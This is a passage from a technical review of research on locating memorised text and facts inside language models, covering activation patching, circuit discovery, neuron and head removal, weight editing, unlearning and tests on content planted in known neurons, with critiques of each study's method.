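Fewer tokens depended on the prefix as the model recited more of a passage. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the opening sentence of *Harry Potter*, which ends "thank you very much". "Thank" depends on the prefix, particularly the vector for "Dursley" at layer 9, while "much" depends only on "thank" and "very", which the model has just written. In other examples, a closing bracket depended on the opening one, and an object on its verb. In passages without a clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer words,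 which fits the head that Stoehr and colleagues found to attend to rare words.

No vector in the prefix carried the whole passage. Most of the dependencies also extended into the middle layers, where a vector reflects context and meaning as well as the token itself. Huang and colleagues conclude that abstract states spread over many tokens trigger the model to recite the passage. They also cite altered prompts that lead to the same continuation, including one about "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one, Privet Drive". But every prompt they cite keeps "Privet Drive", so this rare phrase may explain more of the result than they suggest.

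The test also has two limits. It replaces one vector at a time, so a token would seem independent of the prefix if two positions carried the same information. And it leaves the tokens already generated unchanged. By the twentieth token, the model's input includes the previous nineteen tokens of the passage, which may serve as a new prefix, so a token that doesn't depend on the original prefix may still depend on memorised content.

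The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without having seen the passages, which is a better measure of what general language ability contributes. For the other three quarters, Huang and colleagues ran both models on the same prefix and copied activations from the reciting model into the control. Copying the final layer's vectors produced the next memorised token 85% of the time, so the two models' activations are largely interchangeable. Copying at a single layer could produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four in a row.

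They also measured how much of each block's work the control model's own weights could do. For every feed-forward block, they copied over the activations around it and recorded how often the memorised token appeared (p_none). They repeated this with the block's input copied as well, so that the control's weights processed it (p_in), and then with the block's output copied (p_out). They computed

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

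If the three shares were 20%, 44% and 60%, R would be 24/40, or 60%. The control's weights, which were never exposed to the passage, would then account for 60% of the block's effect. The researchers also calculated R for attention blocks. Most blocks of both types scored above 50%. The feed-forward blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4 scored only about 30%, and Huang and colleagues think these four blocks probably store memorised information.

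Huang and colleagues argue that the model reconstructs a passage token by token, using memorised information for some tokens and general language ability for the rest. The evidence supports this. The abstract also presents the findings as a challenge to the idea that memorisation stems from specific weights, which is harder to accept because the low-scoring blocks point to a partial location. The high scores elsewhere would also be expected if the lower layers retrieved the content and the upper ones processed it, because the copied input would already contain that content. This experiment used models with 160 million parameters, and Huang and colleagues confirmed only the earlier results on prefix tokens in a larger model.

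### Starting a recital and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked whether a model uses the same mechanism to start reciting memorised text and to continue it. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and whose edges carry the output of one node to a later one. A circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task.

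They used GPT-Neo 125M, the model that Stoehr and colleagues had scanned, and found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it continued verbatim for 50 tokens. They shortened each prefix until the continuation no longer resembled the original. At that point, the model's most probable next token leads away from the passage.

To study how a model starts reciting a memorised passage, the researchers paired each shortened prefix with a similar sentence that the model had not memorised but that led it to predict the passage's next token. For example, one prefix describes a South Korean fencer. The memorised text continues with a full stop, but the model assigns "who" a higher probability. The paired sentence describes a South Korean sprinter, and after it the model predicts a full stop.

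One experiment on how a model continues reciting memorised text used the same prefix twice, with a different last token each time. When a full stop follows "is a Polish weightlifter", the model returns to the memorised text with "He", but when "who" follows, it departs from that text with "competed".

The model has about 32,500 edges, and patching each one separately would take a run per edge. Lasy and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead:

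score of the edge from u to v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × average of ∂L/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of node u in the two runs, L measures the model's preference for the memorised token, and the average covers five steps between the two inputs. They kept the smallest set of top-scoring edges that together reached a faithfulness of at least 0.85. A faithfulness of 1 means that patching only these edges shifts the output as far as patching the whole network.

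The circuit for starting had 141 edges and the smallest one for continuing had 14. Random sets of edges had faithfulness scores close to zero. When Lasy and colleagues patched the starting circuit during the continuing task, the model produced the memorised token in 13% of cases, down from 97%, a faithfulness of 1.00. In the reverse test, continuing circuits of 14, 78 and 141 edges scored 0.41, 0.59 and 0.73 on the starting task. They conclude that a circuit that starts a recitation can also maintain it, but a circuit that maintains one can't start it. Some of this difference is due to size, though, because the continuing circuit scored higher when it had as many edges as the starting circuit.

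The choice of pairs is a more serious problem. In the starting pairs, the patch comes from a sentence the model hasn't memorised, so it can't be supplying the memorised passage and may only be making a full stop more likely. In the continuing pairs, any competent model would be more likely to predict "He" after a full stop and a verb after "who", so 14 edges that carry the last token forward might be enough to do this. Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of the 14-edge circuit, and they say their circuits could be artefacts of how they built the pairs. Both circuits also did badly when the team replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the partner prompt.

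On other kinds of text, stopping the model from reciting memorised text was easier than restoring the recitation. On web pages, for example, patching the 14-edge circuit cut the share of memorised tokens from 90.5% to 4.5%. Patching in the opposite direction raised the share from 5.2% to only 23.8%, or to 47.4% with the 141-edge circuit. Lasy and colleagues suggest that stopping recitation may only require making other tokens more likely.

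They also offer a hypothesis that would reconcile their results with those of Stoehr and colleagues, who found memorised paragraphs hard to change. A small trigger circuit might control when the model recites, while the text itself is spread widely through the network. This fits what happened when Eichin and colleagues disabled a single head, probably part of a shared route, in the first layer of a small model. Only 5 of 64 memorised passages that were common in the training data remained extractable, and only 1 of 64 rarer ones. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reports less verbatim recall after pruning redundant heads in Pythia and GPT-2 XL.

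### Guessing and recalling

Huang and colleagues' control model could guess a quarter of the memorised tokens, and a model may be able to complete some whole passages without having memorised them. In their example, Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations word for word. The list occurs only once in the training data, and a checkpoint saved before the model trained on it could already complete it.

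In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tried to separate such cases by looking at attention. For every head, they recorded how much each position draws from each earlier one. They call these values attention weights, but they are activations. Each passage had 64 tokens, so each head produced a 64-by-64 grid of values, which they treated as an image. A passage counted as memorised if Pythia could continue it exactly from its first 32 tokens.

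They merged the heads in each layer into one image and trained small image-recognition networks to sort the passages into categories. These networks suit the task because they recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. A repeated phrase, for example, appears as a diagonal line whose position depends on where the repetition is.

The aim was to find out which set of categories matches visible differences in attention. Dentan and colleagues compared 54 sets and scored each one by its worst category. The measure was F₁, which combines precision (the share of passages assigned to a category that belong there) and recall (the share of its passages that the network finds):

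F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An earlier scheme divided memorised text into passages that are common in the training data, passages that follow a template, and the rest. With unmemorised text as a fourth category, its lowest F₁ was 64.7%. The best scheme had three categories and a lowest F₁ of 89.0%. Fewer categories make the task easier, but the best scheme still scored much higher after an adjustment for chance.

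Dentan and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts text into three categories. "Guess" covers memorised passages whose beginning largely determines the rest, for example because they repeat themselves. "Recall" covers all other memorised passages, and the third category is unmemorised text. The best scheme did not use how often a passage occurs in the training data. They infer that repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely but doesn't create a separate mechanism for it.

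They then traced the classifiers' decisions back to the regions of the images that favoured the correct category over the others. For guessed passages, these regions were mainly in the lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 of the 36 in Pythia 12B, and showed diagonal lines linking parts of the suffix to similar text in the prefix. For recalled passages, the regions were in the last layers and linked each token to the few just before it. For unmemorised text, they were in the middle layers.

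Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code, which is often predictable from its syntax. The signs of memorisation that Stoehr and colleagues found in the lower layers might therefore come from guessing, which may explain part of the disagreement over where memorisation takes place.

But the "guess" category is defined by overlap between prefix and suffix, and overlapping text tends to produce diagonal lines whether or not the model has memorised it. The lower layers may simply be where Pythia matches repeated text. The regions for recalled passages could also reflect how predictable each token is, since the unmemorised passages were not matched for predictability. Dentan and colleagues call their localisation indirect and suggest testing it by disabling attention. Their method also leaves out feed-forward blocks and can't single out a head,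 because it merges the heads in each layer.

### From a restored activation to the stored content

Activation patching intervenes on the model, so its results are stronger evidence than an attention image, although they still concern activations. In the Serena Williams example, restoring the vectors for both parts of her name before the first layer undoes the corruption and brings the probability of "tennis" back to 0.90. These vectors identify her but don't have to contain her sport, which the model can look up later. Restoring the final vector at the end of the prompt also gives 0.90, because that vector already contains the answer. A high indirect effect can therefore occur before, during or after the lookup.

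The vector at "Williams" after layer 15 is also a running total:

h₁₅ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₅ + m₁₅)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer l add to it. Restoring h₁₅ restores all thirty additions together. Layer 4 may have supplied the sport, or the model may not have looked it up yet. Restoring only m₁₅ narrows the search, but that block might just be converting a fact from an earlier layer into a form that later heads can read. Meng and colleagues' experiment with frozen blocks has the same limitation, because it would also detect any processing that has to happen before the model can use the fact.

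The same problem affects passages. If restoring the vector at "Dursley" makes the model predict "thank" again, the vector might contain that word or only the information that this is the start of *Harry Potter*. A researcher could copy the vector into unrelated prompts to see which is more likely. If it contains the word, "thank" should become more probable there, and if it identifies the book, the model might start to mention Hogwarts. The test still wouldn't show which weights put that information in the vector.

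Testing the weights requires keeping a block's input fixed while changing the weights that process it. Huang and colleagues did this by passing the reciting model's activations through blocks of the control model. Where the control's block performed worse, training on the passages must have changed that block's weights in a way that recitation depends on. Those weights might still be part of a learned route, but this is closer to evidence of storage than any result from patching within one model. The test requires a second model from the same checkpoint with nearly identical training, and researchers outside Meta have no copy of Llama 3.1 70B trained without *Harry Potter*.

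## Testing a located region by removing it

Anyone with access to a model's weights can run a removal test, whereas few researchers have a second model to compare weights with. The researcher switches off a located region, runs the model on the memorised passage again and measures how much of it the model can still reproduce. If the model can no longer recite the passage, it needed something in that region to do so. It is harder to tell whether the region stores the passage, because disabling a route the model uses to access it, or damaging the model in general, can have the same effect.

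### What to measure

Suppose a scan selects 1,500 neurons for one poem, and switching them off cuts the share of correct words from 100% to 40%. The drop could come from general damage to the model, so the researcher also measures perplexity on ordinary text. The model might use the same neurons to reproduce any memorised text, so the researcher tests other memorised passages too. Switching off 1,500 randomly chosen neurons shows how much losing that many neurons harms the model, whatever their function.

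Removing a located region can easily have a larger effect than removing random neurons, since most neurons contribute little to any one passage. A stricter comparison is to remove neurons that the same scan selected for a *different* passage, because they also have high scores.

Switching off part of a network usually means setting its activations to zero, which can remove too much. If a neuron's activation is about 2 on every text, later layers have adapted to the constant amount it adds. Setting the activation to zero removes that amount along with anything specific to the passage. Replacing it with its average over ordinary text keeps the constant amount. The choice between zero and the average can change the result, as it did for the circuits Lasy and colleagues studied.

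### Deleting one passage at a time

Chang and colleagues ran removal tests on passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. They collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models, with 32-token prefixes and 48-token suffixes, and 105 for GPT-2 XL. The GPT-2 XL passages include Bible verses, the MIT software licence, the signs of the zodiac and a journalist's email address. For each passage, they switched off the top-scoring neurons in every layer except the lowest, where removing neurons harmed memorised text indiscriminately.

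They measured accuracy as the share of suffix tokens that the model ranks first when given the correct preceding text. Accuracy was close to 100% before removal. The next table shows how many percentage points it fell after they removed 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, about 1,500 neurons in total in GPT-2 XL and 2,500 in Pythia 6.9B.

| Neurons chosen by | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other memorised passages | Pythia 6.9B, target passage | Pythia 6.9B, other memorised passages |
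|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation size | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every method does far better than random choice. The columns for other memorised passages show how much removing one passage's neurons affects the others. Averaged over all pairs, this is also how much a passage loses when another passage's neurons are removed, which is a more demanding comparison than random choice. In Pythia 6.9B, a passage loses an average of 57.7 points when its own Hard Concrete neurons are removed and 14.7 points when another passage's are removed, so about a quarter of the effect is not specific to the passage. In GPT-2 XL, that share is only about 8%.

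Even after the removal, the model predicted over 40% of the target's tokens. It could have guessed some of these without having retained the passage, because the test supplies the correct text before each token. Huang and colleagues' control model could guess about a quarter of memorised tokens this way without ever having seen the passages. When a model writes freely, a single wrong token can end the recitation, so these removals probably stopped most passages from coming out word for word.

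Chang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the masks erase more of the target and integrated gradients do less harm to other passages. Much of this trade-off comes from comparing the methods with the same number of neurons removed. Removing 0.1% of neurons from Pythia 6.9B with the Hard Concrete mask cut target accuracy by 29.2 points and accuracy on other passages by 3.8. Removing 0.5% with integrated gradients had about the same effect, with falls of 32.3 and 4.9 points, so neither method was clearly more specific at that level of erasure.

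They also tested whether the passages depend on a single layer. Removing 0.1% of the neurons from each of 47 layers of GPT-2 XL takes out about 300 neurons. Removing the 300 neurons with the highest integrated-gradients scores from a single layer affected the target passage much less. The lowest layer was the exception, but removing neurons there also severely damaged the other passages. The researchers conclude that memorised information is distributed over many layers. The result is consistent with that, but also with content being stored in a few layers that the model needs many others to retrieve.

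### Addresses and quotations

The damage to other passages is uneven, which the average doesn't show. When Chang and colleagues removed the neurons that Hard Concrete had located for one mailing address in GPT-2 XL, accuracy also fell substantially on other addresses. Removing the neurons for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible similarly reduced accuracy on the others. The researchers found several web pages that collect famous quotations from different poems and books, so these texts may have appeared together in GPT-2 XL's training data.

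They give two explanations. Hard Concrete may fail to separate the neurons for one address from those for another, in which case a better scan would find a smaller, more specific set. Or the model may use the same neurons for several related passages, in which case removing neurons could not delete one address without affecting related passages.

Further experiments could help choose between the two explanations. If any method finds neurons whose removal deletes one address and leaves the rest intact, the second explanation is wrong for that address. Repeated failure to find such neurons would be weaker evidence for the second explanation, since a future scan might succeed. The researcher could also remove the shared neurons and ask the model to repeat an invented address given in the prompt. If the removal disrupts that too, the shared neurons probably handle the *format* of addresses, and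 the particular streets and numbers may be stored elsewhere.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) provides evidence that a model's own organisation can cause such damage. The researchers trained six small language models on Wikipedia with a technique that separates biology from other subjects, applying it to a different share of the training each time, from none to all of it. They then used three unlearning methods, which retrain a model to forget something, to make each model forget biology. Raising the loss on biology by 0.4 also made the models worse at predicting other text. Under two of the methods, this damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the model trained without the technique. Under the third, it was only 1.3 times smaller.

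The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models. Wybitul and colleagues note that their training technique may have changed the models in ways besides separating subjects. Biology is also a far broader target than a mailing address. Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that some of the damage in GPT-2 XL comes from real sharing, which a more precise scan could not avoid.

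### Suppressing recitation without searching for it

A removal test can also succeed with components that nobody chose for their connection to memorised text. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Aryan Chowdhury and Riza Batista-Navarro looked for attention heads that a model could do without. They trained an on-off mask, much as Hard Concrete does for neurons, but over heads. A head stayed on if its learned number α gave a σ(α) above 0.5, and training minimised

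max(0, L without the heads − L with all heads) + λ × (sum of σ(α) over all heads)

Here L is the loss on ordinary benchmark text, Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. The first term is zero unless removing heads raises this loss. The researchers did not use memorised passages to choose which heads to remove. They then counted how many known memorised sequences the model could still continue exactly for 32 tokens from a 32-token prefix. They repeated this with the same number of heads removed at random, averaging over five draws.

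| Model and heads removed | Sequences recited, all heads | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed | Perplexity: all heads, chosen removed, random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 | 10.08, 9.16, 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B, 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56, 7.32, 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90, 6.73, 17.20 |

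Removing the chosen heads from GPT-2 XL eliminated 91.5% of the recitations and slightly improved perplexity on separate Wikipedia text. Removing heads at random eliminated even more recitations but ruined the model. In the two Pythia models, random removal eliminated fewer recitations than targeted removal at this prefix length. The random-removal counts for GPT-2 XL should be treated with caution, because the paper reports the same counts, without explanation, for a second experiment that removed only 558 heads.

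That second experiment chose heads using a different benchmark, LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage. This selected a different set of heads, and removing them also sharply reduced recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is distributed across the attention mechanism. A simpler explanation is that word-for-word recitation is easy to disturb. If removal gave each of the 32 tokens an independent 7% chance of being wrong, only about 10% of the sequences would still be recited correctly, since 0.93³² is about 0.10. A small general disturbance could therefore cause nearly all of the drop in recitation.

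The model's confidence gives some idea of how much memorisation remained. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the scores of the model's two most likely next tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the removal reduced the average gap from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text and from 2.02 to 1.76 on unmemorised text. The pruned model was still much more confident on memorised passages, but these may be easier to predict anyway, and the study didn't match the two groups for predictability.

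Chang and colleagues stopped models from reciting passages by removing only feed-forward neurons, while Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did so by removing only attention heads. Both studies used GPT-2 XL and the same two Pythia models, though with different sets of passages. If stopping the recitation of a passage proved that the removed part stored it, the two studies would place the storage in different parts of the network.

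### Bypassing attention in one layer

A less disruptive intervention leads to the same difficulty. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, bypassed the attention of one layer at a time. Setting an attention block's output to zero could make a model write gibberish, so they made each position attend only to itself. The block still produced the usual kind of vector, but no information could move between positions in that layer.

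The researchers tested GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, using 15,000 highly memorised sequences for each model family. Bypassing a layer in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B greatly reduced exact recitation and had little effect on benchmark scores. Bypassing an early layer also stopped recitation, but left the model unable to write coherent text. Larger models were less affected by the bypass. They conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorisation and the earlier layers are crucial for general ability.

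They support this with a mathematical bound. Let α be the share of attention that the final position already gives to itself, M the largest distance between its vector and that of any earlier position, and W a matrix that approximates the feed-forward block. The bypass then changes the layer's output by at most

(1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + an approximation error

If α is 1, the position draws only on itself and the main term is zero. Each later layer can enlarge the change, so a bypass in an early layer can do more damage. This helps explain the collapse in early layers, but the bound gives only the largest possible change. It also holds for any text, so it isn't evidence that the deeper layers have a special role in memorisation.

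The choice of tests may explain part of the contrast. An exact match over 32 or 50 tokens fails after one wrong token, whereas a multiple-choice benchmark gives full credit if the right answer still scores highest. A fairer comparison would use an equally strict task that needs no memorised passage, such as counting upwards from an arbitrary number. If the bypass disrupted counting as much as recitation, the deep layers would matter for getting long sequences exactly right, and there would be little reason to call them the site of memorisation.

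### When the passage survives

Removal can also fail when the scan has found neurons that contribute to the passage. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied 634 continuations of 20 tokens that OLMo-7B, an open research model, reproduces closely. For each one, they looked for a few feed-forward neurons that directly affect one of its words, found 2.8 on average, and set their outgoing vectors to zero. Greedy decoding still reproduced 69% of the continuations. When they also tried other decoding rules, for 21 outputs per prefix, at least one output came close to the original in 87% of cases. For example, the model still continued the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* as before.

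The most likely reason is that the located neurons were only a small part of what the model used. OLMo-7B has over 350,000 feed-forward neurons, and others may have contributed enough to produce the same words. The rest of the network can also compensate. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right word, and a later neuron subtracts 3 from the score of any word far ahead of the others. Without the first neuron, the word is no longer so far ahead, and the second neuron stops subtracting. The score falls by only 2, so the test understates the first neuron's importance. Most transformers also rescale the vector before each block, which makes the remaining contributions proportionally larger after one is removed.

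A researcher can measure this compensation by removing the neuron twice, once with all later activations held at their original values and once with the later layers free to respond. In the example, the score would fall by 5 in the first run and by 2 in the second, and the difference of 3 would be the compensation. Hakimi and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so we can't tell from their result how much of the passages' survival is due to compensation and how much to neurons the scan missed.

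Changes elsewhere in the network can also make a removal look *more* effective than it should. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, after some attention heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the remaining heads spread their attention much more widely on memorised text. Their average attention entropy, which measures this spread, rose from 1.27 to 3.53. The paper suggests that the removal altered the vectors reaching the later layers, though it doesn't test this. If so, part of the lost recall comes from changes in the remaining heads.

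### Changing what a neuron adds

Hakimi and colleagues obtained much stronger suppression by editing neurons than by removing them. The model uses a vector u to compute the score of a target word, and a neuron with activation a and outgoing vector v contributes a(u · v) directly to that score. The editing method changes v so that u · v shifts by a chosen amount δ while the scores of all other words change as little as possible.

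It can't change one word alone, because OLMo-7B has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 coordinates in each vector. A least-squares calculation finds the best compromise, which achieves only a fraction c of the requested change. The researchers asked for a large reversal of each contribution, and for a contribution that was originally positive the result is

new contribution = (1 − 21c) × old contribution

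If c is 0.2, the new contribution is −3.2 times the old one, so the edited neuron pushes strongly against the word. Removing the neuron would instead bring its contribution to zero. If c is 0.02, the neuron keeps 58% of its original contribution.

The fraction c depends on the word and on the matrix that produces the final scores, not on where the model stores the passage. Yet it was closely associated with whether an edit succeeded. When Hakimi and colleagues edited a single position in each continuation, all 28 continuations with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 with a typical c of at least 0.2.

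The full method edits several positions in the continuation, favouring those with the greatest predicted suppression for the size of the edit. In the test with 21 outputs, 24% of continuations remained recoverable with at most five vector updates each, and 2% with at most twenty. Applying the same kind of edit to random neurons in the same layers left almost all of them recoverable, so the choice of neurons matters.

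But these neurons do not seem specific to the passage. The scan selects only neurons whose outgoing vectors have a particularly strong effect, up or down, on the target word, and such neurons are likely to affect that word in many other texts. In a test of other contexts that call for the same words, five updates damaged 19% of the predictions the model had originally got right, and twenty damaged 53%. An earlier editing method, REVS, damaged 4% but left 32% of the continuations recoverable. In the three other models tested, REVS suppressed recitation better than the new method.

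The researchers also suppressed memorised text without changing the model's weights. They computed the average difference between OLMo-7B's activations on memorised prefixes and on ordinary Wikipedia text, then subtracted half of it at one layer while the model generated text. This left 28% of the continuations recoverable, close to the result of five targeted updates, but made the model repeat itself more. They used the same direction for all 634 continuations, so the method is very unlikely to have depended on finding where any particular one was stored.

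### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Researchers often treat a successful edit as confirmation that they have found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on the causal tracing of facts. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it knew. For each fact and layer, they computed the indirect effect of restoring the feed-forward outputs in and around that layer, as a share of the total effect. They then used ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, to replace the fact with a false one by changing the feed-forward block of one chosen layer. Their measure of success was

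(P(false answer) after − P(false answer) before) / (1 − P(false answer) before)

A score of 1 means that the edited model gives the false answer a probability of 1. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, layers with stronger tracing effects should have higher scores. The correlation between tracing effect and score was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

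The average edit score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. These high scores also make a successful edit poor evidence of where a fact is stored. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME could override them from almost any tested layer.

This can happen partly because each layer adds its output to that of earlier layers. Suppose one block adds 4 to the score of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle. If an edit makes a different block add 9 to the score of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even though the first block still adds 4 to "Seattle". The edit hides the original fact without changing the block that stores it. A false answer can come from any block whose output still reaches the end of the prompt.

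Hase and colleagues tried other kinds of edit, including one that erases a fact without replacing it. Tracing results were related to an edit's success only when the edit was much like tracing itself, in that it aimed to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether locating content in a model helps to remove it. According to *LACUNA* (2026), which introduces a testbed for localisation methods, the evidence shows that when unlearning or editing succeeds, the reason is not that it targeted the parameters these methods select.

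Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that location does matter if the test is demanding enough. In two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, they edited facts about which sport an athlete plays. In one condition they retrained the components that causal tracing and similar methods had selected for their effect on the final answer. In another they retrained the feed-forward blocks where the model seems to look up the sport. They found these blocks by training simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, then choosing the layers where accuracy rose rapidly.

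Both kinds of edit could change the answer to the original prompt, but they differed on other tests. With multiple-choice questions, the model gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often after edits to the lookup blocks than after any of the other localised edits. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 20% is not evidence that those models still had the facts.

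The classifier results suggest why. The classifiers could still identify the true sport almost every time from the early layers of models edited on the basis of tracing, so these models apparently still looked up the right answer and changed it later. After edits to the lookup blocks, much less of the original answer was present at any layer. Retraining randomly chosen feed-forward blocks didn't work as well, so the choice of feed-forward blocks over attention doesn't fully explain the result.

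The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing and argue for a different way of choosing where to edit. They show that edits in the lookup blocks prevent the fact from appearing in later activations, which places these edits closer to where the fact is stored than edits to the final answer. The relearning result depends on the facts about athletes alone, because on a second, more varied set of facts, retraining brought back hardly anything under *any* method. Edits to the lookup blocks did again do best on multiple-choice questions in that set. Finding lookup layers with a classifier also requires a few fixed answers, such as three sports. A 50-token passage has no such categories, and nobody in this dispute tested whether the method can delete one.

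### Content that stays recoverable

A removal test that uses only one prompt and one decoding rule can make deletion look more complete than it is. After Hakimi and colleagues' five-update edits, greedy decoding recovered 14.5% of the continuations, while 21 outputs recovered 24.5%. REVS seemed to do slightly better under greedy decoding, with 12.6% recovered, but did worse with 21 outputs, with 32% recovered. On a sample of 100 continuations, going from 21 to 76 outputs raised recovery from 25% to 29% for the five-update edits and from 28% to 42% for REVS. Every attempt started from the original prefix, so these tests don't show whether other prompts would recover more.

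The researchers therefore claim only that they reduced reproduction under the conditions they tested. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also call their method, which leaves the remaining weights unchanged, a mitigation rather than unlearning, and they warn that longer prompts or sampling might still recover the text. Later fine-tuning has also revived models' recall of books they did not recite under ordinary prompts.

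Someone who uses stronger edits to delete a passage also risks damaging the model's ability to predict other text. When Hakimi and colleagues applied their five-update edits to 50 continuations one after another, perplexity rose from 16.6 to about 18. After 100, it had risen by between 1.5 and 108, depending on the order of the edits. Only 4% of the continuations were then recoverable, but in the worst case the model had become bad at predicting almost any text, so its failure to reproduce the passages was no longer evidence of where it had stored them.

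## Testing scans on content planted in a known place

A removal test can't show whether a scan picked the right weights, because nobody knows which weights those are. Ordinary training updates nearly every weight at every step, so later updates from other documents alter or reuse the weights that one passage changed. Even a complete record of every update would show only which weights the passage once affected, and the finished model may no longer rely on them.

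*LACUNA*, a testbed from July 2026, explains that using a trusted scan's results as the answer key is circular, because the comparison measures only whether two methods agree. Suppose one scan selects 500 neurons for a poem and a new scan selects 450 of the same ones. If both scans tend to select neurons that handle line breaks in any poem, they will agree closely and both be wrong. An answer key based on removal tests would have a similar flaw, because it would give high scores to scans that find access routes to the content rather than the content itself.

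Experimenters can instead plant new content in a known place by training it into only the weights they choose, then check whether a scan finds those weights.

### One sentence in a random set of neurons

Alongside their removal tests, Chang and colleagues tested scans on sentences they had planted in known neurons. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had all been trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and picked 0.1% or 1% of the feed-forward neurons at random from all layers. They then trained only the outgoing vectors of those neurons until the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.95 per token.

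A scan then scored all the feed-forward neurons and selected the same percentage from each layer. The measure of success was

recall = number of planted neurons selected / number of planted neurons

Planting a sentence in 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons in Pythia 6.9B involves about 524 neurons. The top 0.5% of neurons ranked by Hard Concrete, the mask that switches neurons almost fully on or off, included 82.3% of the planted neurons, or about 431. A random selection of the same size, about 2,600 neurons, would include two or three planted ones.

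But the other 2,200 or so selected neurons were wrong, so only about one in six was right. Even a perfect scan would have got only one in five right, because it would have selected five times as many neurons as the experimenters had planted. When the scan selected only 0.1% of neurons, the same number as the experimenters had planted, 46.4% were right.

The next table gives the results for Pythia 6.9B with content planted in 0.1% of neurons. The third column is derived from the second, and the last gives the results when the scan ranked all neurons together instead of layer by layer.

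| Neurons chosen by | Recall, top 0.1% | Recall, top 0.5% | Share of top 0.5% that was right | Recall, top 0.5% of whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4% | 82.3% | 16.5% | 55.8% |
| Slimming | 48.5% | 71.0% | 14.2% | 64.3% |
| Activation size | 34.0% | 59.5% | 11.9% | 50.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3% | 39.6% | 7.9% | 28.9% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

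Hard Concrete loses its lead in the last column, which does not correct for the scores' bias towards the lower layers. The usual correction takes an equal share from each layer, which matches how the experimenters planted the sentence, at random across all layers. Nobody knows how naturally learned content is spread over the layers, so the 82.3% may overstate how well the method would locate it.

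The result for activation size is surprising, since this score only multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing vector. The planting itself may explain the result. Training changes a neuron's outgoing vector in proportion to the neuron's activation, so the vectors of the most active chosen neurons change most, and many of them probably become longer. The score may therefore reflect a side effect of planting that naturally learned content wouldn't show. Ranking neurons by vector length alone would help to test this.

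For the same reason, a chosen neuron that is inactive on the sentence hardly changes. It stores almost nothing but still counts as planted, so a scan that leaves it out unfairly loses recall. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the chosen weights may not contribute.

Despite these flaws, the planting test can distinguish neurons that store the new sentence from those that only help the model recite it, which a removal test can't. To recite the definition of the Gamma variant, the model also needs frozen neurons, such as those that help it write "is one of the variants of". Removing these neurons could well stop the recital, so a removal test would count them as a success, whereas the planting test counts them as errors because they hold nothing the model learned from the new sentence. Many of the 2,200 wrong neurons may be of this kind.

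### Invented people in scattered weights

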